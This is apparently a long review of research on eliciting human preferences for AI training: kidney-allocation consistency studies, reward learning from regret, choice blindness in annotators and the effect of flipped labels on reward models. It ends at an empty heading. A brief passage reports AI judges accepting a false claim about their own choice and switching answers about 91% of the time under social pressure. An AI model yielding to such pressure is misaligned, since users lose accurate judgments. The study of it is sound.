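A larger experiment let people state their preferences in ordinary language. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each person marked 100 test comments to keep or remove, then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each. They trained one filter by labelling examples, wrote keyword rules for another, and for the third told a language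 model what they wanted removed.

The three filters were almost equally accurate on average. But participants wanted to keep about 65 of the 100 comments, so a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The written descriptions caught a much larger share of the unwanted comments, 21 percentage points more than the labelled examples and 23 points more than the keyword rules. The comments they removed were about as likely to be unwanted as those the other filters removed.

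This favours stated preferences, but the filters also used different models. The descriptions went to GPT-4, which could already recognise a threat or an insult, while the labelled examples trained a much simpler classifier that had to learn from a short labelling session. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to give the same language model a person's description in one test and her labelled examples in another.

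Keyword rules could include conditions and exceptions. For example, a rule could remove attacks that mention politics unless they also mention gun rights. One participant tried to remove personal attacks on organisations with a rule that removed any comment containing both a word from a list of attacks and a word from a list of organisations. The rule failed because a comment can contain both without attacking the organisation. Although the participant could state the condition they wanted, keyword rules could not check whether an attack was aimed at the organisation.

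Participants did not clearly prefer any of the three methods overall. They found labelling easiest when they had only an intuitive sense of what they disliked, and writing descriptions easiest when they had a clear general preference. Keyword rules suited specific topics, such as a distressing news event. When their descriptions failed on subtle cases, many participants added comments as examples, combining a stated preference with labelled choices.

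## Repeated answers and decision rules in kidney allocation

In the food donation study, the researchers could not tell whether people whose fitted models did badly were wavering or following rules the models could not express. Researchers have since looked at both possibilities in studies of kidney allocation, in which members of the public choose between two fictional patients.

### The same cases over two weeks

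Boerstler and colleagues asked people to decide 60 kidney allocation cases a day on ten weekdays. Their first study described each patient by decades of life gained from the transplant, child dependants, past drinking and serious crimes. The second used the five features in the table below. Most cases were random, but the same six appeared in every session. In the second study, each of the six appeared twice per session, so a participant could see it up to 20 times. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which left 19 and 52 people.

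Three of the six repeated cases were designed to be easy, and three to divide people. The table shows one easy case and the three hard ones from the second study, with patient A's value before patient B's. Stability is the average share of repetitions on which a participant gave their own more frequent answer.

| Case | Years gained | Elderly dependants | Years waiting | Weekly work hours | Weight | Answers for A | Stability |
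|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 20, 30 | morbidly obese, normal | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 25, 20 | 2, 1 | 5, 7 | 10, 30 | normal, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 10, 20 | 1, 0 | 5, 3 | 20, 40 | underweight, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 5, 10 | 0, 2 | 7, 3 | 20, 30 | normal, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time in the hard cases and at most 1% in the easy ones. In the first study, only one of the three supposedly hard cases really divided participants, and its rate was 10%. (The article's summary gives a wider range, 10% to 18%.) Some participants always chose the same patient in a hard case and others chose each patient about half the time, but only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

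These figures imply a limit on how well any model can predict the answers. In the first hard case, a model that makes one prediction per participant can match at most about 86% of the answers on average. The true limit is probably a little lower, because this measure somewhat overstates consistency.

In the second hard case, a single prediction for everyone would match only 52.9% of the answers, but the best prediction for each participant would match 86.4%. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people, so a model fitted to each person can learn it.

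Over all six cases in the second study, stability averaged 93.1%. The researchers also fitted a model to each participant's answers, and these models were 89% accurate on average. If the random cases were about as hard as the repeated ones, the models were close to the highest accuracy possible given how often participants changed their answers.

### Why people changed their answers

Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations for why people changed their answers. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because people's slower answers were no more stable than their answers as a whole. In each hard case, participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the second hard case, for example, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Accidental clicks were probably rare. In the second study, participants were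 asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time in any repeated case.

Another explanation was that people struggle to compare many features at once. The hard cases in the second study all differed in five features, but so did one of the easy cases, which had a stability of 99%. This is evidence against the explanation, but six cases are too few to rule it out.

The best-supported explanation was that people change their answers when two patients seem almost equally deserving. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the patients. In the hard cases, participants with a larger gap between the two patients' scores answered more consistently (a correlation of 0.43). This is slightly circular, because the repeated cases were among the answers used to fit the weights, and switching between two patients pulls their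 scores together. But each hard case supplied only 2 of the 60 answers in a session, so the circularity probably had little effect on the correlation.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, agreement between sessions was only 89%, because sixty answers are not enough to determine the rule exactly.

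The 89% comes from simulated people who never wavered, so a real person who keeps one rule but wavers over close cases would score lower. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that participants changed how they decided from one session to the next, but it could also come from this wavering. The small gap between 80% and 73% understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than the models of single sessions.

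### How people explain their decisions

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. They began by asking which features of a patient should count. Almost everyone soon mentioned age, and most considered life expectancy and time on the waiting list relevant. Participants disagreed about dependants, obesity, past drinking or smoking, and criminal records, but most thought working hours should not count.

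People who agreed that a feature mattered often had different reasons, which led to different rules. Some thought the patients who had waited longest deserved to go first. Others treated the wait as a sign of how long someone had been on dialysis. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and some counted the wait only when it was in that range.

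Each participant then decided three cases while explaining their reasons. The first case involved a conflict between two features the participant had called relevant. The other two came from the stability study, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

Half of the participants described thresholds or other rules that a straight line can't represent. One participant did not want to weigh the suffering of one bereaved child against that of two, so considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. The same participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter.

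Several rules were conditional. Two participants said a patient's children mattered only if they were young. Another looked at dependants only when the patients would gain a similar number of years. A fourth gave waiting time more weight in the third case than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other respects.

In the third case, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years, while patient B had none and would gain 20. One participant could not decide, so they chose B, who would gain more years. Another thought the other features cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. A third chose A because, with 10 more years, A would leave behind a young adult instead of a child, but said they "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards. Eight participants settled hard cases by a single feature in this way, and four gave the patients points.

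Participants found it harder to describe their method in general. When interviewers showed them five strategies, most said that weighing the features came closest to what they did, but they could say only which features counted more, not how much more. Some described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had just decided. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave for particular choices, which suggests that someone collecting stated preferences should ask for rules while the person has a concrete case in front of them.

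The interviews show that people readily state conditional rules, but they do not show that the rules are accurate. The doubts about introspection apply to these rules too, and three cases per person are too few to test whether a rule predicts the choices of the person who stated it.

### Error, learning or indecision

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that working hours should not count, but in the second case used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A stability study would count such a change as an inconsistency, although the later answer is based on more considerations and is probably the better guide to what the person wants.

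The measure of stability cannot identify such changes. A participant who picks patient A in the first eight sessions and B in the last two is 80% stable, as is one whose two choices of B are scattered across the sessions. The first may have changed their mind, while the second looks undecided. The order of the answers would help distinguish them. The double repetitions in the second study would also help, because an undecided participant should switch about as often within a session as between sessions, while one who is learning should switch mainly between sessions. But the average stability figures combine all the repetitions.

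Each kind of change calls for a different response. If the changes are errors, the answer the person gives most often is the best estimate of their preference. If the person has learned something, a model should rely on their latest answers. If the person is undecided, neither answer is correct, and a model should give each patient a probability near 50%. An allocation system would then need another way to decide, such as a lottery or a human committee. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care about the outcome even if the participant is indifferent.

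A person can also change answers while keeping the same rule, if the rule depends on something the case does not mention. The first kidney study listed the number of child dependants but not their ages. A participant who counts dependants only if they are young children may choose different patients if she imagines a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday. Four interviewees said they needed more information to decide, and that it might change their answer. Asking people what they had assumed would distinguish such changes from indecision.

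Researchers can't avoid the problem by using only cases that people answer consistently. In the easy case, almost any plausible set of weights predicts that the kidney should go to the patient who has waited seven years instead of one. Only the harder cases show how someone trades waiting time against years of life, and people waver on those.

### An editing rule for each feature

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that can represent many of the rules from the interviews. The models first apply an editing rule to each feature to convert its value into points. The rule may be a straight line, a step, a curve that levels off, or zero for a feature the person ignores. One feature can also determine which editing rules apply to the others, which lets the models represent conditional preferences.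 The models then add up each patient's points and compare the totals, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula. A linear model is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line and none depends on another feature.

The researchers fitted these models to the answers from the stability study. In one participant's model, a patient's first dependant added many points, but a second added few. Decades of life gained mattered only for patients without dependants. Heavy drinking counted strongly against a patient, and past crimes hardly mattered.

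The table gives invented points for someone who decides in roughly this way. The last column shows the straight lines that best fit the edited scores if every combination of values is equally common.

| Feature | Editing rule | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants (0, 1 or 2) | 0 points for none, 2 for one or two | 1 per dependant |
| Drinks a day (0, 2 or 4) | −0.3 per drink | −0.3 per drink |
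| Decades gained (1, 2 or 3) | without dependants, −0.9, 0 or 0.9; with dependants, 0 | 0.3 per decade |

Patient A has one dependant, did not drink and would gain one decade of life. Patient B has two dependants, had two drinks a day and would gain two decades. Under the editing rules, both get 2 points for having dependants and none for the decades, and B loses 0.6 for drinking. A scores 2 and B scores 1.4, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the participant will choose A. The linear model gives A 1.3 points (1 for the dependant and 0.3 for the decade) and B 2 points (2 for the dependants and 0.6 for the decades, minus 0.6 for drinking). It predicts a 67% chance that the participant will choose B, because it adds points for the second dependant and the extra decade, although this participant cares about neither here.

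These three features can describe 27 different patients, who form 351 pairs. The two models favour opposite patients in only 32 of those pairs, most of which are close calls where the participant would often waver anyway. If the participant's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the edited scores, the linear model is only about 3 percentage points less accurate across all the pairs. A model can therefore misdescribe how a person decides and still predict most of their choices.

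The real results fit this pattern. After removing the repeated cases, Cousins and colleagues used 15 participants from the first study, with about 383 answers each, and 40 from the second, with about 330 each. They fitted each model to 70% of a participant's answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. They also tested five simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews.

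| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules and the linear model predicted real people's answers about equally well. For the participant described above, the editing rules predicted 78% of answers and the linear model 76%, with results varying by 4 or 5 points between data splits. The editing rules had a clearer advantage on the simulated people, and they recovered thresholds the researchers had built in, such as a point for any patient who had waited more than six years.

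These accuracy figures don't show that the participants used the editing rules. The simulations show that the method can find such rules when they exist, but a flexible model may also fit a threshold to chance patterns in a few hundred answers. Nobody asked the participants whether the fitted rules described their reasoning, and the interviews were with a separate group of people. Cousins and colleagues say that their models still need testing with users.

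The models show that researchers can search for a conditional preference without knowing in advance which feature the others depend on. The program tried each feature in that role and kept the one that best predicted answers set aside for this purpose. It had well over 200 answers per person to learn from, more than in the food study, and it considered only one such feature at a time.

Scores still can't represent some of the rules from the interviews. Suppose someone gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, but chooses the patient with more dependants if the difference is five years or less. Patient A would gain 25 years and has no dependants, B would gain 20 and has one, and C would gain 15 and has two. This person prefers B to A and C to B, because each of those pairs differs by only five years, but prefers A to C, because they differ by ten. No scores can produce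 this cycle, since B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. Cousins and colleagues assume that such cycles don't occur in the ideal process they want to model, but acknowledge that real decisions can contain them.

### Choice rules when the true reward is known

Nobody can check a model of a participant's kidney allocation choices against the participant's true preference. In a game, however, researchers can assign points to each outcome, teach participants the point values, and see whether a program can recover those values from their choices.

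Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, did this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Participants watch two short clips of the vehicle's movements and say which is better. Most programs that learn from such answers assume that people favour the clip in which the vehicle earns more points, called its partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead respond to regret, which is how many points the moves in a clip cost compared with the best possible play:

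regret = best total from the start − (points earned in the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

Suppose each move loses 1 point and the goal is five moves away, so the best total from the start is −5. In one clip, the vehicle makes two moves towards the goal. It scores −2 and ends three moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip, it makes two moves away from the goal, scores −2 and ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to regret instead gives the first clip a 98% chance, which is surely closer to how people choose.

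*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return. In the example, the program would fit points per move to the choices and get 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, although the true score is −1 for either. The fitted numbers predict the choices perfectly and even favour the right moves on this grid. But they measure how good each move is rather than what the player is trying to achieve. If the goal moved, a vehicle using the true score of −1 per move would still take the shortest route to it, while one using the fitted numbers would go to the old location.

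A rule can also fail when people follow it exactly. Knox and colleagues prove this for partial return with several examples. In one, a safe move earns 0 points, and a risky move either wins some points or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky move is better on average if a win is worth 11 points, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, people who judge clips by the points earned will prefer a win to the safe move and the safe move to a loss, so even unlimited answers from them would not show which move is better.

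Inconsistent answers would help in this example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often someone picks the worse outcome indicates how much worse it is, while perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the outcomes. People who judge by regret can give useful answers without being inconsistent. If a win is worth 11 points, they prefer every clip of the risky move to the safe one, even a clip in which the risky move loses.

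Another example is adding a constant to every score, which is harmless when a model only has to rank single options. In the grid game, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per move adds 2 points to every move. The difference in points between two clips of equal length stays the same, so answers based on partial return would not change. But with +1 per move, the best strategy is to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points.

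Knox and colleagues prove that regret does not have these problems. Given unlimited answers from people who judge by regret, a program that assumes they do so finds a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. The proof shows that regret would be a good rule for people to follow, but not that they follow it, so the researchers tested this with people recruited online. In a delivery game, players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller losses that depended on the road. The researchers report that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and that the rewards learned with it led to better play. Judging by regret still requires people to recognise good moves when they see them, which is less likely in a game they don't understand well.

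### Training people to follow the assumed rule

A developer can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the rule to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but each number predicted choices significantly better among people who saw it than among people who didn't. Programs trained on these answers also more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal play, except with the largest sets of partial-return answers, where the results were equal.

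A developer who does not yet know the reward can't display such numbers. So in a second experiment, the researchers taught people to work out either regret or partial return themselves and to choose by it. Each group had only ten people, who judged 50 pairs each. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended rule significantly better. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards. But programs learned comparatively poor rewards from people trained in partial return, although those people had followed the rule more closely. This may be because answers based on partial return can leave out information about which behaviour is best, as Knox and colleagues proved.

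The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game with a spaceship and new rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. They suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game wore people out. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the rule, which supports this explanation.

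The simplest method was to change only the question people were asked, with no training. This also moved answers towards the intended rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

These choice rules are mostly the same for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, because each response counts as a single move. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks with many decisions.

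Their experiments also had an advantage over a study of values, because participants already knew how many points everything was worth and the training only had to change how they turned those points into answers. If researchers taught kidney participants to add up points for every feature, the answers would probably become more consistent and fit a linear model better. But a participant who thinks a second dependant should make no difference might then start counting it, and nobody could tell from her answers that she had ever thought it irrelevant.

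## Annotators whose choices were swapped

The stocking experiment could not show which shoppers had explained their choice wrongly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

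Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that they mentioned or picked out in interviews afterwards brought the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. But they were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. The researchers called the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

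People explained choices they had not made about as confidently, and in as much detail, as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature found only in the photograph they were holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others still described the face they had chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman.

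### Swapped AI responses

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with people labelling AI responses. Fifty participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations labelled by annotators. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants a single response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, it was the response they had rejected.

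Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%) and let the other 91% pass. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share that passed. This interval treats the swaps as independent, but all 18 objections came from 11 people, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Nine other people never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so 20 of the 50 participants (40%) showed some awareness.

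Many participants may have had little preference between two mediocre answers, and so little reason to object when their choice was swapped. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers and annotators who created the dataset agreed with each other about 63% of the time.

### What the justifications describe

Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

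| Justification | Number |
|---|---|
| Says that the response shown is not the one selected | 18 |
| Describes the response originally selected | 69 |
| Describes the response shown | 42 |
| Too vague to match to either response | 71 |

One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained the association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness, which was not in the answer they had picked.

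These results matter to developers who collect written rationales with their labels to learn why annotators prefer one response. The 42 justifications that describe the response shown after the swap can't explain the original choices. Annotators may write such rationales by looking for something good in the response in front of them. They could do the same without a swap, and the rationale would then look genuine. The 71 vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any label.

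The 69 justifications that describe the original response are more encouraging, because they suggest that these participants remembered something about what they had chosen, even though they did not object to the swap. Some of the matches may be accidental, since two answers to the same question are often similar. Sorting the justifications of unswapped choices in the same way would show how often accidental matches occur.

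A developer could test a rationale by showing it to a second reader, along with both responses but not the label, and asking which response it supports. If the reader can only guess, the rationale adds nothing to the label. If the reader picks the response the annotator rejected, the label may be a mistake. Even a rationale that passes this test may not be the real reason for the choice. Annotators could instead write their reasons before choosing, with both responses in view, but writing down reasons for liking jams changed the students' ratings.

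### Noticing without objecting

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with 41 people who chose between colour photographs and 23 who chose between black-and-white faces. Each person saw eight swaps. Participants objected at the time to 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked which choices had been swapped. Participants identified 115 of 138 photograph swaps that they had not objected to, but only 20 of 68 face swaps.

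Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when they did not object. This suggests surprise, but it does not show what they consciously knew. Some people who objected to only some of the swaps said they had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program was faulty. Of the ten people who never objected to a photograph swap, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen anyway. People may therefore make up reasons because they are going along with the task, not because they are mistaken about what they chose.

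Identifying a swap later does not prove that someone noticed it at the time. A participant who has been told about the swaps can work out which choices were swapped if she remembers both the picture she liked and the picture she had to explain. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their evidence is also much stronger for photographs than for faces, which are hard to remember. Whether people noticed at the time matters for judging if they know their own preferences, but Wu argues that it doesn't matter for AI training, because an annotator who notices a wrong label and keeps quiet leaves it in the data.

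Other researchers have replicated choice blindness, although its frequency varies widely. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found it in three experiments with faces, including one with 442 people on Prolific (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). In another, a fake Windows error interrupted the session, and an actor posing as a researcher either fixed it confidently or admitted while fixing it that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of people who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

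Participants who trust the experimenter may assume they misremembered. Wu's participants may have trusted the page in the same way, since it clearly displayed what they had supposedly selected. Familiarity with the options probably matters too. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. An expert judging answers in her own field might notice far more swaps than Wu's participants did.

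### Unnoticed swaps and wrong labels

Wu's 91% does not measure how many labels were wrong, because participants chose while they could see both responses and the swap came afterwards. An annotator who always picked the better response but immediately forgot her choices could miss every swap, and her labels would still be perfect. Catching every swap would not show that an annotator's choices were stable either, since she might choose differently if she saw the same pairs the next day. Unlike Boerstler and colleagues, who repeated kidney cases, Wu did not repeat any comparisons, and he had no independent standard for which response was better. The experiment does show that people often monitor or remember their choices poorly.

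Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, provide evidence that people can keep their original judgment even when they don't notice that the record of it was changed. They asked 88 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces. A program then moved three of the ratings by 3 points, displayed the ratings again, and asked participants to explain some of them. Participants objected to 41% of the changes.

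The researchers then revealed that some ratings had changed and asked participants to recall their original ones. Participants gave exactly the original rating for 52% of the changes they had noticed and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the altered rating in only about 3% of cases, though the changes shifted recalled ratings slightly towards the altered ones on average. Participants may also have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but that would mean their judgments were fairly stable, which is what matters for labels.

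Eyewitness identification allows a more direct test because it has a right answer. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field study in which researchers swapped the face that pedestrians had chosen from a lineup. At the time, 68% did not report the change, and 40% still missed it in a questionnaire afterwards. Witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely to report the swap in the questionnaire. But Sagana and colleagues note that people who objected immediately had been no more accurate than people who did not, so missing a swap is weak evidence that the original choice was wrong.

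Choice blindness is a more direct problem for quality checks. If a developer shows annotators one response at a time and asks them to confirm that they preferred it, the annotators may approve labels that a software error has reversed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that nobody found until months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A better check would show both responses without the original label and ask the annotator to choose again.

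Wu also tested 15 AI judges by calmly telling each one, falsely, that it had picked the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The judges could still read their earlier answers, so they didn't need to remember them. When those answers contained only a label without reasoning, one judge, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Social pressure had a much larger effect, with the typical judge switching about 91% of the time when the experimenter correctly described its choice but disagreed with it.

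### Flipped labels and reward models

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped a random share of the labels before training, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on another 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

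The reward margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the held-out test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. But DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy on the test pairs, which was about 67% with no flips, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flipped labels and 4.5 points at 30%. It reached chance level only when half of the labels were flipped. Wu cites earlier work that also found reward models robust to random flips below 30% to 40%.

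The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B. If a share s of the labels is flipped at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s

A model that fits these labels perfectly gives A and B the following difference in scores.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
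| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score difference halves when about 19% of labels are flipped, but A keeps the higher score until half are flipped, so accuracy on this pair does not change before that point. If only 60% of annotators had preferred A, the difference would halve at about 25%. The figures for Wu's two models fall outside this range, so real models do not follow the calculation exactly.

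Doubling every score would restore a halved margin without changing which response scores highest, so a halved margin does not mean that the reward model is half as good. In RLHF, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer could compensate by halving the penalty. The smaller margin is also appropriate in one sense, because labels with more errors justify less confidence.

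Changes in the order of the responses are more serious, and they can also fail to show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained without flips. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The wrong labels may not have caused all of these reversals, because small changes in training can also make a model rank close pairs differently.

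Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the clear pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close pairs. In training, each label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label. A correct label has a strength of 0.5 if the scores are equal, but only 0.12 if the preferred response is already 2 points ahead. Correct labels for clear pairs therefore add little once the model has learned to rank those pairs.

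This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on the clear pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the even pair. Based on the formula alone, flipping clear pairs should do more harm. Perhaps the clear pairs had obvious cues, such as an insulting reply, that the model could still learn from other pairs, while the close pairs depended on subtler cues that were harder to learn elsewhere. Other researchers would need to repeat the test with different models to find out.

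The selective test also exaggerates the effect undecided annotators would have. Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, which trained the models to consistently prefer the wrong response in close pairs. An annotator who can't decide between two responses would instead pick each about half the time.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random response. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because the labels then contained no information about which response people preferred. The flawed models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, but this was also inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

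To measure improvement, Wu scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on the unflipped labels. But that model came from the same dataset and matched only about two thirds of the test labels. The results therefore show how far flipped labels move a reward model from its original version. People would have to compare the chosen responses to find out whether they were actually worse.

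## Repeated and reworded items in PRISM and PluriHarms

The experiments with swapped responses don't show whether people would make the same choice again. To find that out, researchers have to ask for the same judgment more than once. Political scientists were doing this with survey questions by the 1960s. Ghafouri and colleagues apply those political scientists' ideas to two public datasets in which people rated either AI responses or requests to AI systems.

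### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was so low that many people might as well have answered at random. These people apparently had no opinion, and their answers are called non-attitudes. Later work suggests that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

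In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of instability, called preference reversal, in which people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. For example, someone offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $80 may choose the first because she will probably win, then name a higher price for the second because thinking about money draws her attention to the $80. People also choose differently depending on wording, such as whether they read about a 90% survival rate or the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

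In 1995, Slovic argued from such findings that people often construct their preferences while answering. A constructed preference can be as unstable as a non-attitude, but it contains some information about what the person cares about. For example, a woman might think of patients who can't afford a doctor and say that an AI system should answer medical questions, then later think of bad advice and say that it shouldn't.

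### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at every later turn. The researchers did not tell participants what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own views. They acknowledge that such a scale is demanding to use and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

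For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses to them. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and one about how to traffic children was the example for 100. For each of 5,692 original prompts, a language model wrote 11 versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A program then selected mostly borderline versions, with at most two from the same original.

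### Similar prompts with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares texts by meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs of ratings | Differ by 15 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

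Many of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM were not repeats. Although 135 had identical prompts, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person rated two different responses, and the task is to rate better responses higher. The total is also uncertain. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%), and they do not explain the difference.

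The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it records about its pupils. In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, the person was responding to a real difference, because they rated the prompt that the researchers consider more harmful more than 15 points higher than the other.

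### The 44 exact repeats

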